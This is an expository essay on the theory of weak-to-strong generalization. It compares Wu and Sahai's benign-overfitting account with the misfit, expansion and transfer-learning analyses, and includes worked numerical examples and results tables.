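# Wu and Sahai's theory of weak-to-strong generalization compared with other theoretical accounts

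## What a theory of weak-to-strong generalization has to explain

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a strong model (the student) trained only on labels from a weaker model (the teacher) can make fewer errors than the teacher. The teacher's labels are called pseudolabels because some of them are wrong, while clean labels are the correct ones from the task itself. The finding matters to AI safety because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and human judgments would then serve as the pseudolabels. It is also surprising, because training pushes the student to agree with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong. Between May and October 2024, four groups of theorists published proofs that the student can still make fewer errors than the teacher, and they give different explanations for why.

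### The experiment behind the question

The question goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023. AI assistants learn partly from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they could hardly do for, say, a million lines of intricate code. Nobody could study the supervision of superhuman systems directly, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

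For each task, they finetuned a small pretrained model on clean labels and used its predictions on held-out examples as pseudolabels. They then finetuned a large pretrained model on those pseudolabels. They also finetuned the large model on clean labels to measure how well it could do under good supervision. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The "GPT-2-level" teachers were small members of that family, not GPT-2 itself.

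Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) ÷ (clean-label student − teacher)

Suppose a teacher has 60% accuracy, its student has 72%, and the same student trained on clean labels has 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points over its teacher, so the performance gap recovered is 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches its own clean-label accuracy scores 1.

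On 22 language benchmarks, covering subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Students did less well on chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best first move. They recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers, and larger students recovered less than smaller ones with the same teacher, though recovery could exceed 40% when student and teacher were close in size. Results were worst for reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging because, of the three tasks, reward modelling is closest to the human supervision that the experiment is meant to imitate.

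Changes to the training recipe can recover much more of the gap. When Burns and colleagues added a term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, the median recovery on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), acknowledged that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. More recently, *Trust Functions* (2026) reported students that nearly match clean-label training on knowledge questions, mathematics and chess puzzles after a filter removes the least trustworthy pseudolabels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent a week tuning known methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, running their own experiments, reached 0.97 after five further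 days, but their best method brought no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The theories of 2024 mostly address the more basic question of why plain training on pseudolabels should recover any of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons their experiment may make human supervision look more promising than it is. First, a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so at copying them, whereas GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes. Second, GPT-4's pretraining data already contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks, so the pseudolabels only had to bring out knowledge the model already had. Both points make it important to know what prevented copying in the experiment and whether it would still do so under human supervision.

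### Why the student should copy

A student that matched its teacher on every input would have the teacher's error rate and a performance gap recovered of zero. Burns and colleagues expected plain training on unlimited data to produce this outcome. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) start from the same concern in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that a powerful enough classifier should fit its teacher perfectly.

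Averaging over many examples does not explain how a student outperforms its teacher, because a trained teacher's errors are not random. The teacher is a fixed function of its input, so it misjudges the same kinds of input in the same way each time, and further pseudolabels only add evidence for the mistake. If it instead flipped 40% of its labels at random, a student that saw a thousand similar inputs could go with the majority and be right nearly every time. Lang and colleagues set aside the standard theory of noisy labels because a teacher's errors are systematic. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, go further and require that their student be able to represent the teacher exactly, so it could copy the teacher's mistakes.

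Students in the experiment did copy some of their teachers' mistakes, since they agreed with their teachers on test inputs more often than the teachers were right. In reward modelling with a large gap between teacher and student, accuracy on clean test labels often rose and then fell before the student had finished its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point, which can only be identified with clean labels, would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap in reward modelling and 15 more on the language tasks. Yet larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to fit them. A satisfactory theory has to explain both the copying and this effect of student size.

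An online essay of 2025, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn the typos, and ends up with something close to the corrected text. The essay argues that a strong enough student with unlimited pseudolabels will inevitably go back to imitating its teacher, errors included. If that is right, every account of weak-to-strong generalization depends on some limit on what the student can express or how much data it sees, and the accounts can be compared by which limit they assume.

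### Three yardsticks

The theories do not all use the same standard of success. The lowest standard is that the student beats its teacher, which means a performance gap recovered above 0. A student with 61% accuracy would meet this standard if its teacher had 60%. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove results of this kind in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

A stricter standard requires the student to approach or match the performance of the same model trained on clean labels, which means a performance gap recovered near 1. Wu and Sahai's positive result meets this standard because their student's error tends to zero as the problem grows.

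Another question is whether the student can beat its counterpart trained on clean labels, which would give it a score above 1. It could, because clean labels are not necessarily the best ones to train on when data is limited. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, holding the number of training examples fixed.

These standards cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. Suppose that examples are so scarce that the student reaches only 70% on clean labels, while its teacher, trained separately, has 80%. If the student reaches 75% on pseudolabels, it has beaten its clean-label counterpart but is still worse than its teacher. The formula gives (75 − 80) ÷ (70 − 80) = 0.5, which wrongly suggests a partial success. The measure makes sense only when the student would outperform the teacher if trained on clean labels.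 The number of clean labels allowed in the comparison also matters, because in practice they are scarce and pseudolabels are easy to obtain.

### The linear setting that most of the theories share

We can't prove theorems about GPT-4, so most of the theories study a simplified model. In this model, a pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and finetuning leaves the features fixed. It adjusts only a final linear layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the prediction in regression, and its sign determines the class in two-way classification. Any advantage the student has over the teacher comes from better features.

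Charikar and colleagues point out that practitioners often finetune only the last layer. Wu and Sahai add that when finetuning barely moves a network's weights, the whole network behaves approximately like a linear model on fixed features. But a theory with fixed features cannot explain how training on a weak teacher's labels improves the features themselves, as it did in Burns and colleagues' experiment. On a subset of their language tasks, a linear layer trained on clean labels over frozen features averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full finetuning. When they first finetuned the network on the weak teacher's labels and then fitted the linear layer on clean labels, it averaged 78%.

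The student is also overparameterized: it has more weights to adjust than training examples. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the labels exactly, right and wrong labels alike, and the theory needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual choice is minimum-norm interpolation, which takes the shortest vector that fits. If the rows of a matrix X hold the features of the training inputs and y holds their labels, the solution is

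w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Gradient descent that starts from zero weights tends toward this same solution, so the rule is less arbitrary than it looks.

The behaviour of the shortest vector depends on the feature covariance, a matrix that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Its eigenvectors are directions in feature space, and for features with mean zero, each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the data along its direction. Minimum-norm interpolation favours directions with large eigenvalues, because a small weight there has a large effect on the output. The eigenvalues also determine how much an error in a weight affects predictions. In regression, the error on fresh inputs is the sum, over all directions, of the eigenvalue times the squared error in the weight.

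An example with two features shows this. The first feature is 3 or −3 and the second is 1 or −1, with all sign combinations equally likely, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The correct weights are (1, 0). The teacher has learned (1, 2), which is correct for the strong feature and wrong for the weak one, and its error is 9·0² + 1·2² = 4. A student trains on a single input, (3, 1), with the teacher's score of 5 as the pseudolabel. The shortest weights that reproduce this score are (1.5, 0.5), and their error is 9·0.5² + 1·0.5² = 2.5. If the training input were (3, −1) instead, the student would learn (0.3, −0.1), with an error of 4.42. The student's average error over the two cases is 3.46, which is lower than the teacher's, even though both use the same features and training rule. If the student trains on both inputs, it has as many examples as features, so only (1, 2) fits and it copies the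 teacher exactly.

With a better teacher, at (1, 0.5), the same procedure instead raises the average error from 0.25 to 0.385, because the student also loses some of what the teacher got right.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out the general version for regression in which teacher and student share the same features. The student keeps only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the span of the student's training inputs, and on average it keeps a larger share of the components along directions with large eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the teacher's signal and errors shrink equally and the student gains nothing. Once there are as many examples as features, the student copies the teacher exactly.

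### Disagreement on training inputs and on fresh inputs

In the example, the student reproduced its pseudolabel perfectly but still was not a copy of its teacher. A student that interpolates always matches its teacher on the training inputs, so the two can differ only on fresh inputs. Ildiz and colleagues contrast their student, which fits its teacher's labels exactly, with the students of Charikar and colleagues and of Lang and colleagues, which avoid fitting the teacher's mistakes. But Charikar and colleagues define misfit as the average squared difference between student and teacher over the whole data distribution, which is disagreement on fresh inputs. A student can match its teacher on every training input and still have a large misfit in this sense, so the two descriptions conflict less than they seem to.

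The amount of disagreement between student and teacher also doesn't show which of them is right more often. In a two-way classification task, exactly one of them is correct whenever they disagree. The student's gain in accuracy over the teacher is therefore the share of inputs where it corrects the teacher minus the share where it gets wrong what the teacher got right, while its disagreement rate is the sum of the two. If the teacher is 60% accurate and the student is 72% accurate, the student may have corrected 12% of the inputs and introduced no errors, or corrected 22% and introduced errors on 10%. A theory that infers improvement from disagreement needs a further assumption to rule out these new errors.

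The four main papers, by the date each first appeared:

- **May 2024:** Charikar and colleagues prove that in regression, under suitable conditions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.
- **May 2024:** Lang and colleagues bound the student's error in classification when wrongly labelled inputs have enough rightly labelled neighbours, a condition they call expansion.
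- **October 2024:** Wu and Sahai prove that a student can fit every pseudolabel from a teacher barely better than chance and still approach perfect accuracy.
- **October 2024:** Ildiz and colleagues prove that a well-chosen teacher's labels can serve a student better than the same number of clean labels.

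## Wu and Sahai: learning from a teacher that is close to guessing

Wu and Sahai study a case in which the teacher's accuracy falls towards 50%, the level of random guessing, as the problem grows. Under the right conditions, the student's accuracy still rises towards 100%. This happens through benign overfitting, in which a model fits imperfect labels exactly and still predicts well on new inputs.

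### The model

The task is binary classification. The teacher learns from n inputs with clean labels, and the student learns from m = n^u fresh inputs with pseudolabels, where u is greater than 1. For example, n = 10,000 and u = 1.5 give a million pseudolabels. Both models train a linear layer on fixed features by minimum-norm interpolation. Each pseudolabel is the sign of the teacher's score, though using the score itself would change only constants.

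The features are Gaussian with mean zero. A few "favoured" features vary a lot and the rest vary little. Three exponents describe the student's features:

- **p** sets the number of features, d = n^p, with p > 1.
- **r** sets the number of favoured features, s = n^r, with 0 ≤ r < 1.
- **q** sets the share of the total variance that the favoured features hold between them, n^(−q), with 0 < q < p − r.

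Each favoured feature then has a variance of about n^(p−q−r), and each unfavoured feature a variance of about 1. For a given p, a smaller q + r increases the variance of the favoured features relative to the unfavoured ones. The teacher's features follow the same pattern with exponents p′, q′ and r′.

The true label is the sign of a single favoured feature, which teacher and student share. The student also has all the teacher's other features, with the same ones favoured, and only their variances differ. The student's advantage is that the true feature stands out more clearly among its features than among the teacher's.

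Because of this overlap, the student can represent the teacher exactly, so it can imitate the teacher. Any weighted sum of the teacher's features is also a weighted sum of the student's, with the weights adjusted for the different variances. The overlap also rules out an easier problem, in which the teacher's errors depend on something the student cannot represent and so are like random noise to the student.

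### Survival and contamination

On a fresh input, the student's score is the sum of two independent parts. One is the true feature multiplied by a number that Wu and Sahai call the survival, which measures how much of the true signal has come through both rounds of training. The other part is Gaussian noise from all the remaining features, and its size is the contamination. The student's accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two:

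accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(survival ÷ contamination)/π

Accuracy is 53% when the ratio is 0.1, 75% when it is 1, and 97% when it is 10. Proving that the student succeeds requires showing that the ratio grows without limit as n grows.

Clean labels are the simpler case. Minimum-norm interpolation gives each feature a weight roughly in proportion to how well it tracks the labels over the training set. The true feature tracks them consistently, so its total grows like n. An irrelevant feature tracks them only by luck, which grows like √n, but there are about d such features and their combined effect grows like √(nd). The true feature also gets a boost from its larger variance, V = n^(p−q−r). The ratio of survival to contamination is therefore about V√(n/d), and its square is n^τ, where

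τ = p + 1 − 2(q + r)

The model succeeds if τ is positive, because the ratio grows, and ends up guessing if τ is negative, because the ratio shrinks. The other favoured features also add contamination, but with n clean labels they cannot prevent success, because there are fewer of these features than training examples.

The true feature predicts the pseudolabels only slightly better than chance. But over m pseudolabels, this slight, consistent association grows in proportion to m, while chance agreement grows like √m, so enough pseudolabels can make up for a poor teacher. The teacher's mistakes come mostly from its many unfavoured features. Minimum-norm interpolation doesn't favour these features in the student either, and the student has far too few examples to learn which combination of them the teacher uses. The student fits the wrong pseudolabels by spreading small weights over a huge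 number of features, whose contributions mostly cancel out on a new input.

The proof is harder than this sketch because the pseudolabels depend on all of the teacher's features at once. Earlier analyses of benign overfitting in classification assumed that the labels depend on a single feature, so Wu and Sahai had to develop new tools.

### What the theorems say

Theorem 3.2 has these conditions:

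- The true label is the sign of one favoured feature, and the teacher's features are a subset of the student's in the sense above.
- q + r > u and q′ + r′ > 1.
- There are not too many pseudolabels: u < (p + 1 + q + r − q′ − r′)/2.

Under these conditions the theorem puts the boundary between failure and success at

u = q′ + r′ − min{1 − r, τ}

Above this value the student's error tends to 0, and below it the error tends to 1/2. Wu and Sahai needed the upper limit on u for technical reasons, but they believe it is essentially tight.

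Theorem 3.3 also requires the teacher to end up guessing, which means that τ′ = p′ + 1 − 2(q′ + r′) is negative. A range of suitable values of u exists as long as p + 1 > q + r + q′ + r′.

The condition q + r > u also means that there are too few inputs to recover the favoured features by principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance without using labels. The student therefore could not have found these features that way, and the pseudolabels are essential.

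### A worked example

Suppose the student has (p, q, r) = (2, 1.3, 0.3) and the teacher has (p′, q′, r′) = (1.3, 1.0, 0.2). Then τ′ = 2.3 − 2.4 = −0.1, so the teacher's accuracy tends to chance. For the student, τ = 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, so its accuracy would also tend to chance if it were trained on only the teacher's n clean labels. With pseudolabels, the boundary is at u = 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. The explicit upper limit on u is 1.7, but the condition q + r > u is stricter here, so the theorem applies only for u < 1.6.

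For comparison, m clean labels would be enough for the student once u exceeds 2(q + r) − p = 1.2. The difference between 1.4 and 1.2 is the price of using a poor teacher, and in general it equals q′ + r′ − 1 whenever τ is smaller than 1 − r. With n = 10,000, the exponents translate as follows:

| | Exponent u | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Student succeeds on clean labels | above 1.2 | 63,000 |
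| Student succeeds on pseudolabels | above 1.4 | 400,000 |
| Theorem's range ends | 1.6 | 2.5 million |

About 15 of the student's 100 million features are favoured, with a variance of about 40. The teacher has about 158,000 features, and its 6 favoured ones have a variance of only 2.5.

These counts are not predictions, because the theorem describes the limit as n tends to infinity and ignores constants and logarithms. Convergence is also very slow. By the estimate V√(n/d), the teacher's ratio at n = 10,000 is about 0.63, so its accuracy is 68% rather than 50%. With 100 million clean labels, the teacher's accuracy would still be 62%. The student also doesn't become accurate as soon as it passes a boundary. At 63,000 clean labels, its ratio is about 1, so its accuracy is about 75%.

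### Simulations and the question of bootstrapping

Wu and Sahai simulated the procedure with n = 50. In both of their settings, the teacher's exponents were (1.4, 0.9, 0.5), which give its favoured features practically the same variance as the others, and its accuracy was close to chance. With student exponents of (2, 0.6, 0.6), the student's favoured features have about 26 times the variance of its other features. The theory predicts success in this setting, and the student's accuracy rose as the number of pseudolabels increased. With (1.5, 0.6, 0.8), the ratio is only 1.6, and the theory predicts failure.

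The agreement is encouraging, but the test is mild. In the successful setting τ is 0.6, so in theory the student could also have learned from the 50 clean labels. The simulation therefore does not test the most striking case, in which both teacher and student would fail on the clean labels but the student succeeds on pseudolabels. The theorem's range of u is also narrow in this setting, from 1 to 1.2, which corresponds to 50 to about 109 pseudolabels. Accuracy rose gradually across the simulations, without the jump from chance to perfection that the theorem describes in the limit.

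If teacher and student have the same features, the theorem's conditions for going from guessing to perfect accuracy cannot all hold, because the condition for a suitable range of u becomes τ > 0 while the condition for the teacher to be guessing becomes τ < 0. Wu and Sahai conclude that a model cannot bootstrap its own performance by training on its own labels. This conclusion is about going from chance to perfect accuracy in classification. Zeinalpour and Najafi's regression results show that a modest gain does not require better features, but Wu and Sahai's much larger gain relies on them.

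### More than two classes

Wu and Sahai extend their result to multilabel classification, where one input can belong to several classes. Training is then roughly a separate yes-or-no problem for each class, and the student succeeds in the same regimes as before.

This has a consequence for ordinary multiclass problems, in which each input belongs to exactly one class. The usual clean label is "one-hot", meaning that it gives a yes for the correct class and a no for all the others. With 1,000 equally common classes and 100,000 examples, each class gets only about 100 positive labels. A weak teacher could instead give a yes or no for every class separately, so that an input may receive several positive labels. Wu and Sahai argue that in some regimes a student succeeds on these weak multilabels but would fail on the same number of clean one-hot labels. The weak labels are less reliable but carry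 more information per example. The same idea motivates the common practice of training students on a teacher's full set of scores instead of only its top choice. The full multiclass case, in which the teacher supplies one-hot labels, remains unproved.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The Gaussian assumption is probably the least important. Wu and Sahai say it could be relaxed to a broader family of distributions whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. They chose two levels of variance because that was the simplest setting they could analyse, and they expect more complicated patterns to take considerable work.

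The assumption of a single true feature matters more, because it makes the transition sharp. In real data, the direction that determines the label rarely lines up with one of the main directions of variation. Wu and Sahai argue that the student's accuracy would then move between two intermediate levels, say from 60% to 80%, instead of from 50% to 100%. This fits better with experiments on language models, where the student recovers only part of the performance gap, but it also means that the theorem's student is perfect because the task is idealized.

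The most important assumption is that whatever misleads the teacher is inconspicuous to the student. Wu and Sahai also consider a third, intermediate level of variance, where the teacher relies mainly on a direction that is unfavoured among its own features but moderately prominent among the student's. They expect the student, given enough pseudolabels, to learn that direction and imitate the teacher, even while it still has more features than examples. There could still be a range in which the student beats the teacher, and it would be wider if the misleading direction were less prominent. They also expect imitation once pseudolabels far outnumber features and the models are trained by gradient descent, but they prove neither claim.

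The intermediate case is the worrying one for human supervision. Burns and colleagues raised the danger that a future model could be very good at predicting human mistakes. In Wu and Sahai's terms, such a model would have prominent features for those mistakes. The theorem assumes that the student has no such features, so it gives little reassurance here.

### A claim that plain training tends to fail

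A competing theory reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a language model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, each of which is a linear function of the input. Training is meant to bring out one of these concepts. The teacher demonstrates the right concept but with distorted weights, and the student fits the teacher's labels while a penalty of strength η pulls it back towards its original weights. Its expected squared error is then at least

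[T + η²S + η(1 − α)(1 − c)] ÷ (1 + η)²

Here T and S are the squared biases of the teacher and the original strong model, α is the original model's weight on the right concept, and c measures how closely the teacher's weights align with the correct ones. The student has the teacher's bias when the penalty is weak and the original model's bias when the penalty is strong.

The number of labels does not appear in the bound, so more data cannot bring the error to zero. But the bound still allows the student to be better than its teacher. If η = 1 and the two biases are equal, the first two terms add up to only half of the teacher's squared bias.

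Wu and Sahai reply briefly that their results show when plain training on weak labels does succeed. The two results are compatible because they cover different situations. Somerstep and colleagues give their student a fixed number of weights, and their bound holds even with unlimited labels, a case in which Wu and Sahai also expect the student to imitate its teacher. Wu and Sahai's student has many more weights than labels, and its success depends on having so few labels.

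Somerstep and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by having the strong model rewrite the labels before it trains on them. In one of their examples, the small model Falcon 7B answers questions in the style of a pirate and names the wrong actor as the star of a film. Given some of these pirate answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 picks up the style but names the right actor. GPT-3.5 did worse when it was finetuned directly on Falcon's answers. Asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", which it could list before finetuning, it replied in pirate style and listed none. Rewriting works only if the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, as GPT-3.5 did in this example.

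### Benign overfitting in a small neural network

Wu and Sahai's features stay fixed during training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) removes this limitation by studying a small neural network that learns its own features. Each input has three patches, two with signals about the label and one with random noise. Some signals are easy, and others are hard because they appear with either a plus or a minus sign, so their effects cancel out in a linear model. The teacher is a linear network and can only guess when all of an input's signals are hard. The student is a two-layer network that can learn each sign separately.

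This teacher is far more accurate than Wu and Sahai's, and the student improves for a different reason. Some inputs contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The teacher uses the easy signal to label them correctly, and the student can then learn the hard signal from these examples.

When data are scarce, the student fits its pseudolabels mainly by memorizing noise. Oh and colleagues prove that this overfitting is benign above one threshold number of pseudolabels and harmful below another, and that the two thresholds differ only by a constant factor. In the benign case, the student's error falls well below the teacher's. In the harmful case, the student's error rate is still at least 12% of the share of inputs that have only hard signals, while the teacher gets about half of those inputs wrong.

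With abundant data, the student instead predicts the true label of every training input early in training, including those with wrong pseudolabels. Oh and colleagues prove this for a student that stops training at the right moment. In their simulations, further training made the student fit the wrong pseudolabels too, and its accuracy on fresh inputs fell. They do not prove this decline, but they suggest that once the student has learned the correctly labelled examples, the mislabelled ones dominate its updates.

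Their simulations show all three outcomes with a teacher that is 85% accurate. A student trained on 75 pseudolabels fitted them perfectly and did about as well as the teacher on fresh inputs. A student trained on 2,000 also fitted its training labels but beat the teacher. A student trained on 20,000 came close to perfect accuracy early in training and then got worse.

A test on altered images of handwritten digits weakly supports the same conclusion. Oh and colleagues dimmed the digits from 4 to 9, surrounded every image with noise, and had models tell pairs of even digits from pairs of odd ones. With 500 pseudolabels, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 pseudolabels and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. These are averages over five runs, and the standard deviation of the student's accuracy ranged from 1.2 to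 4 points, so the rise and fall in its advantage could be partly due to chance.

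## Misfit and expansion: students that cannot absorb the teacher's mistakes

Wu and Sahai's student could copy its teacher exactly but has too few pseudolabels to do so. The two theories from May 2024 rely on obstacles that can persist even with unlimited pseudolabels. In Charikar and colleagues' theory, the student's features cannot express some of the teacher's mistakes. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the student gives similar inputs the same label, so it cannot follow a teacher that labels them differently.

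### The misfit theorem

Charikar and colleagues study regression and measure all errors as average squared differences on fresh inputs. Their main theorem is

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 1.0 and the misfit is 0.3, the student's error is at most 0.7. The teacher can be any function at all, but the student has to meet four conditions:

- It trains by minimizing squared error.
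- The functions it can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Linear functions of fixed features meet this condition.
- The correct function is in this set.
- It finds the best fit to the teacher over the whole data distribution, as if it had unlimited pseudolabels.

The proof uses plane geometry, treating each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the functions. The student's functions form a convex region that contains the truth T, while the teacher W usually lies outside it. Training finds S, the point in the region closest to W. The angle at S in the triangle TSW can't be acute. If it were, a small step from S towards T would lead closer to W, and convexity keeps that step inside the region, so S would not be the closest point. Since the angle is at least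 90 degrees, the teacher's error (the squared length of WT) is at least the sum of the student's error (the squared length of ST) and the misfit (the squared length of SW).

For a linear student, the region also extends from S in the direction away from T. The same argument then rules out an obtuse angle, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. In this case, the student drops the part of the teacher's mistake that its features cannot express and copies the rest in full.

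Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and has a limited number n of pseudolabels. This version adds error terms that depend on how closely the student can approximate the truth, and others that shrink slowly as n grows, like n^(−1/4).

### Does the gain match the misfit?

To test the theorem, Charikar and colleagues built artificial tasks from a random five-layer network. They pretrained a two-layer network as the teacher and an eight-layer network as the student, froze the features of both, and trained linear layers on 100 new tasks. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, whether the student had the correct features or had learned its own.

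When they swapped the two networks, the misfit instead matched how much worse the student was than its teacher. The same happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 20,000 examples to 1,250, because the smaller network then learned better features than the larger one. A large misfit therefore indicates that the student has improved on its teacher only if the student's features can express the right answer, which the theorem assumes.

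The gain also tracked the misfit when models predicted the properties of real molecules. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the teachers were two-layer networks of different widths with much less pretraining. Charikar and colleagues used these experiments to try out a rule for choosing among students trained by different teachers: pick the one with the lowest value of teacher error minus misfit. These are the results for Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat:

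| Teacher's width | Teacher error − misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The rule picks the best student, although that student's lead of 0.05 is about as large as the variation between the three data splits. In every row, the student's error is 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit, so the theorem's conditions hold only approximately here. The rule also has limited practical use, because estimating the teacher's error requires clean labels, and anyone who has those can measure each student's error directly.

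### From regression to classification

Most of Burns and colleagues' tasks were classification tasks, which the original theorem does not cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is high when a model gives the correct class a low probability. With this loss, the misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and depends on their order. The paper shows that the geometric argument also works for a broad family of loss functions called Bregman divergences.

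Mulgund and Pabbaraju's guarantee requires two changes to ordinary training, which penalizes the student most for giving a low probability to a class to which the teacher gives a high one. They reverse the comparison, so the largest penalty is for giving a high probability to a class to which the teacher gives a low one. They also replace the single final layer with a weighted average of k such layers, because classifiers with a single final layer do not form a convex set. The guarantee then holds up to an error that shrinks like 1/√k.

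With k = 100 and GPT-2 as the teacher, larger versions of GPT-2 had a lower test loss than their teacher on all four language datasets. Larger students also had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which could not happen if the theorem's conditions held. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to students that could not represent the tasks exactly. The misfit and the gain matched more closely when they used the predictions of the best student trained on clean labels as the ground truth. Their guarantee also covers only the loss, which can fall without accuracy rising.

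### Expansion and robustness

Lang and colleagues work with classification from the start, and their teacher may leave some inputs unlabelled. They distinguish pseudolabel correction, where the student is more accurate than the teacher on the inputs the teacher labels, from coverage expansion, where the student also does well on the inputs the teacher leaves unlabelled.

Their running example is a teacher that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. It gets "an incredible waste of two hours" wrong and "a horrible waste of two hours" right. A student that gives both sentences the same label must disagree with the teacher on one of them. If most of the teacher's labels around a mistake are correct, a student that copied the mistake would also get many of the nearby reviews wrong.

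Three definitions make this precise:

- **Neighbourhood:** the set of inputs similar to a given one, such as the paraphrases of a sentence.
- **Robustness:** a student is robust at an input if it gives all the neighbours of that input the same label as the input itself. A more general version of the theory requires this only for most neighbours.
- **Expansion:** take the correctly labelled inputs of one class on which a possible student is both right and robust. If they make up more than a share q of all the correctly labelled inputs, their neighbours must make up more than c times as large a share of the wrongly labelled ones.

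Suppose c is 0.8 and a student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labelled inputs. The neighbours of these inputs then include more than 72% of the wrongly labelled ones. The student gives these neighbours the same label, which is the right one, so it corrects at least 72% of the teacher's mistakes.

Theorem 4.1 turns this into a bound on the student's error. For the inputs of one class, let α be the teacher's error rate, which must be below 1/2. Let D be the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher on fresh inputs, and ρ the share of inputs where the student is not robust. The theorem requires expansion with q below ¾(1 − 2α). It also requires that the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust on at most a share (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the inputs. Then

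student error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

If the student is robust everywhere, this guarantees an improvement over the teacher when D is less than 1.5cα. More disagreement weakens this guarantee but strengthens the one in the misfit theorem. Charikar and colleagues can count all disagreement as improvement because their student is the best fit to the teacher in a set that contains the truth. Lang and colleagues do not assume this, so in their theorem the disagreement may include new errors.

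Theorem 4.2 covers inputs without a pseudolabel. It guarantees low error on them if they have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the incorrectly pseudolabelled inputs, and if the student fits the pseudolabels well and is mostly robust.

### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb reviews. The student was a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model, and other language models produced the paraphrases that served as neighbours. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs:

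| | Expansion c | Teacher error | Disagreement D | Bound | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The theory guarantees an improvement only on negative reviews, and the student improved only on those. On reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled, the student's error was 0.16 for negative reviews and 0.29 for positive ones, much better than guessing.

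The bounds in the table come from a sharper version of Theorem 4.1:

student error ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ] ÷ (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα)

The formula reproduces the reported bounds if ρ is set to 0, which amounts to assuming the student is robust everywhere. This probably matters little for the negative reviews, because ρ would have to exceed about a quarter before the guarantee of improvement disappeared. The estimates of c are less certain, because the theorem requires the lowest value over all possible students and Lang and colleagues could only search a sample. The test also covers only one dataset and one simple teacher, so the agreement is encouraging but far from conclusive.

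The result depends on the student's features. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce every pseudolabel, including the wrong ones, and could only guess on the other reviews.

### Can either theorem explain Wu and Sahai's result?

One can work out what each theorem would guarantee when the teacher is close to guessing and the student can represent the teacher exactly, although neither was designed for that case.

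The misfit theorem does not guarantee a gain in Wu and Sahai's model. If the teacher supplies its real-valued scores, which would change only constants in their results, the teacher's function is among those the student can learn. The best fit over the whole distribution is then the teacher itself, so the misfit is zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out the same limitation in their version of the theorem. The gain in Wu and Sahai's model comes from limited data, which keeps the student far from this best fit. Charikar and colleagues' version for limited data does not guarantee this gain either, because its error terms are small only when pseudolabels are plentiful relative to the complexity of the functions the student can learn.

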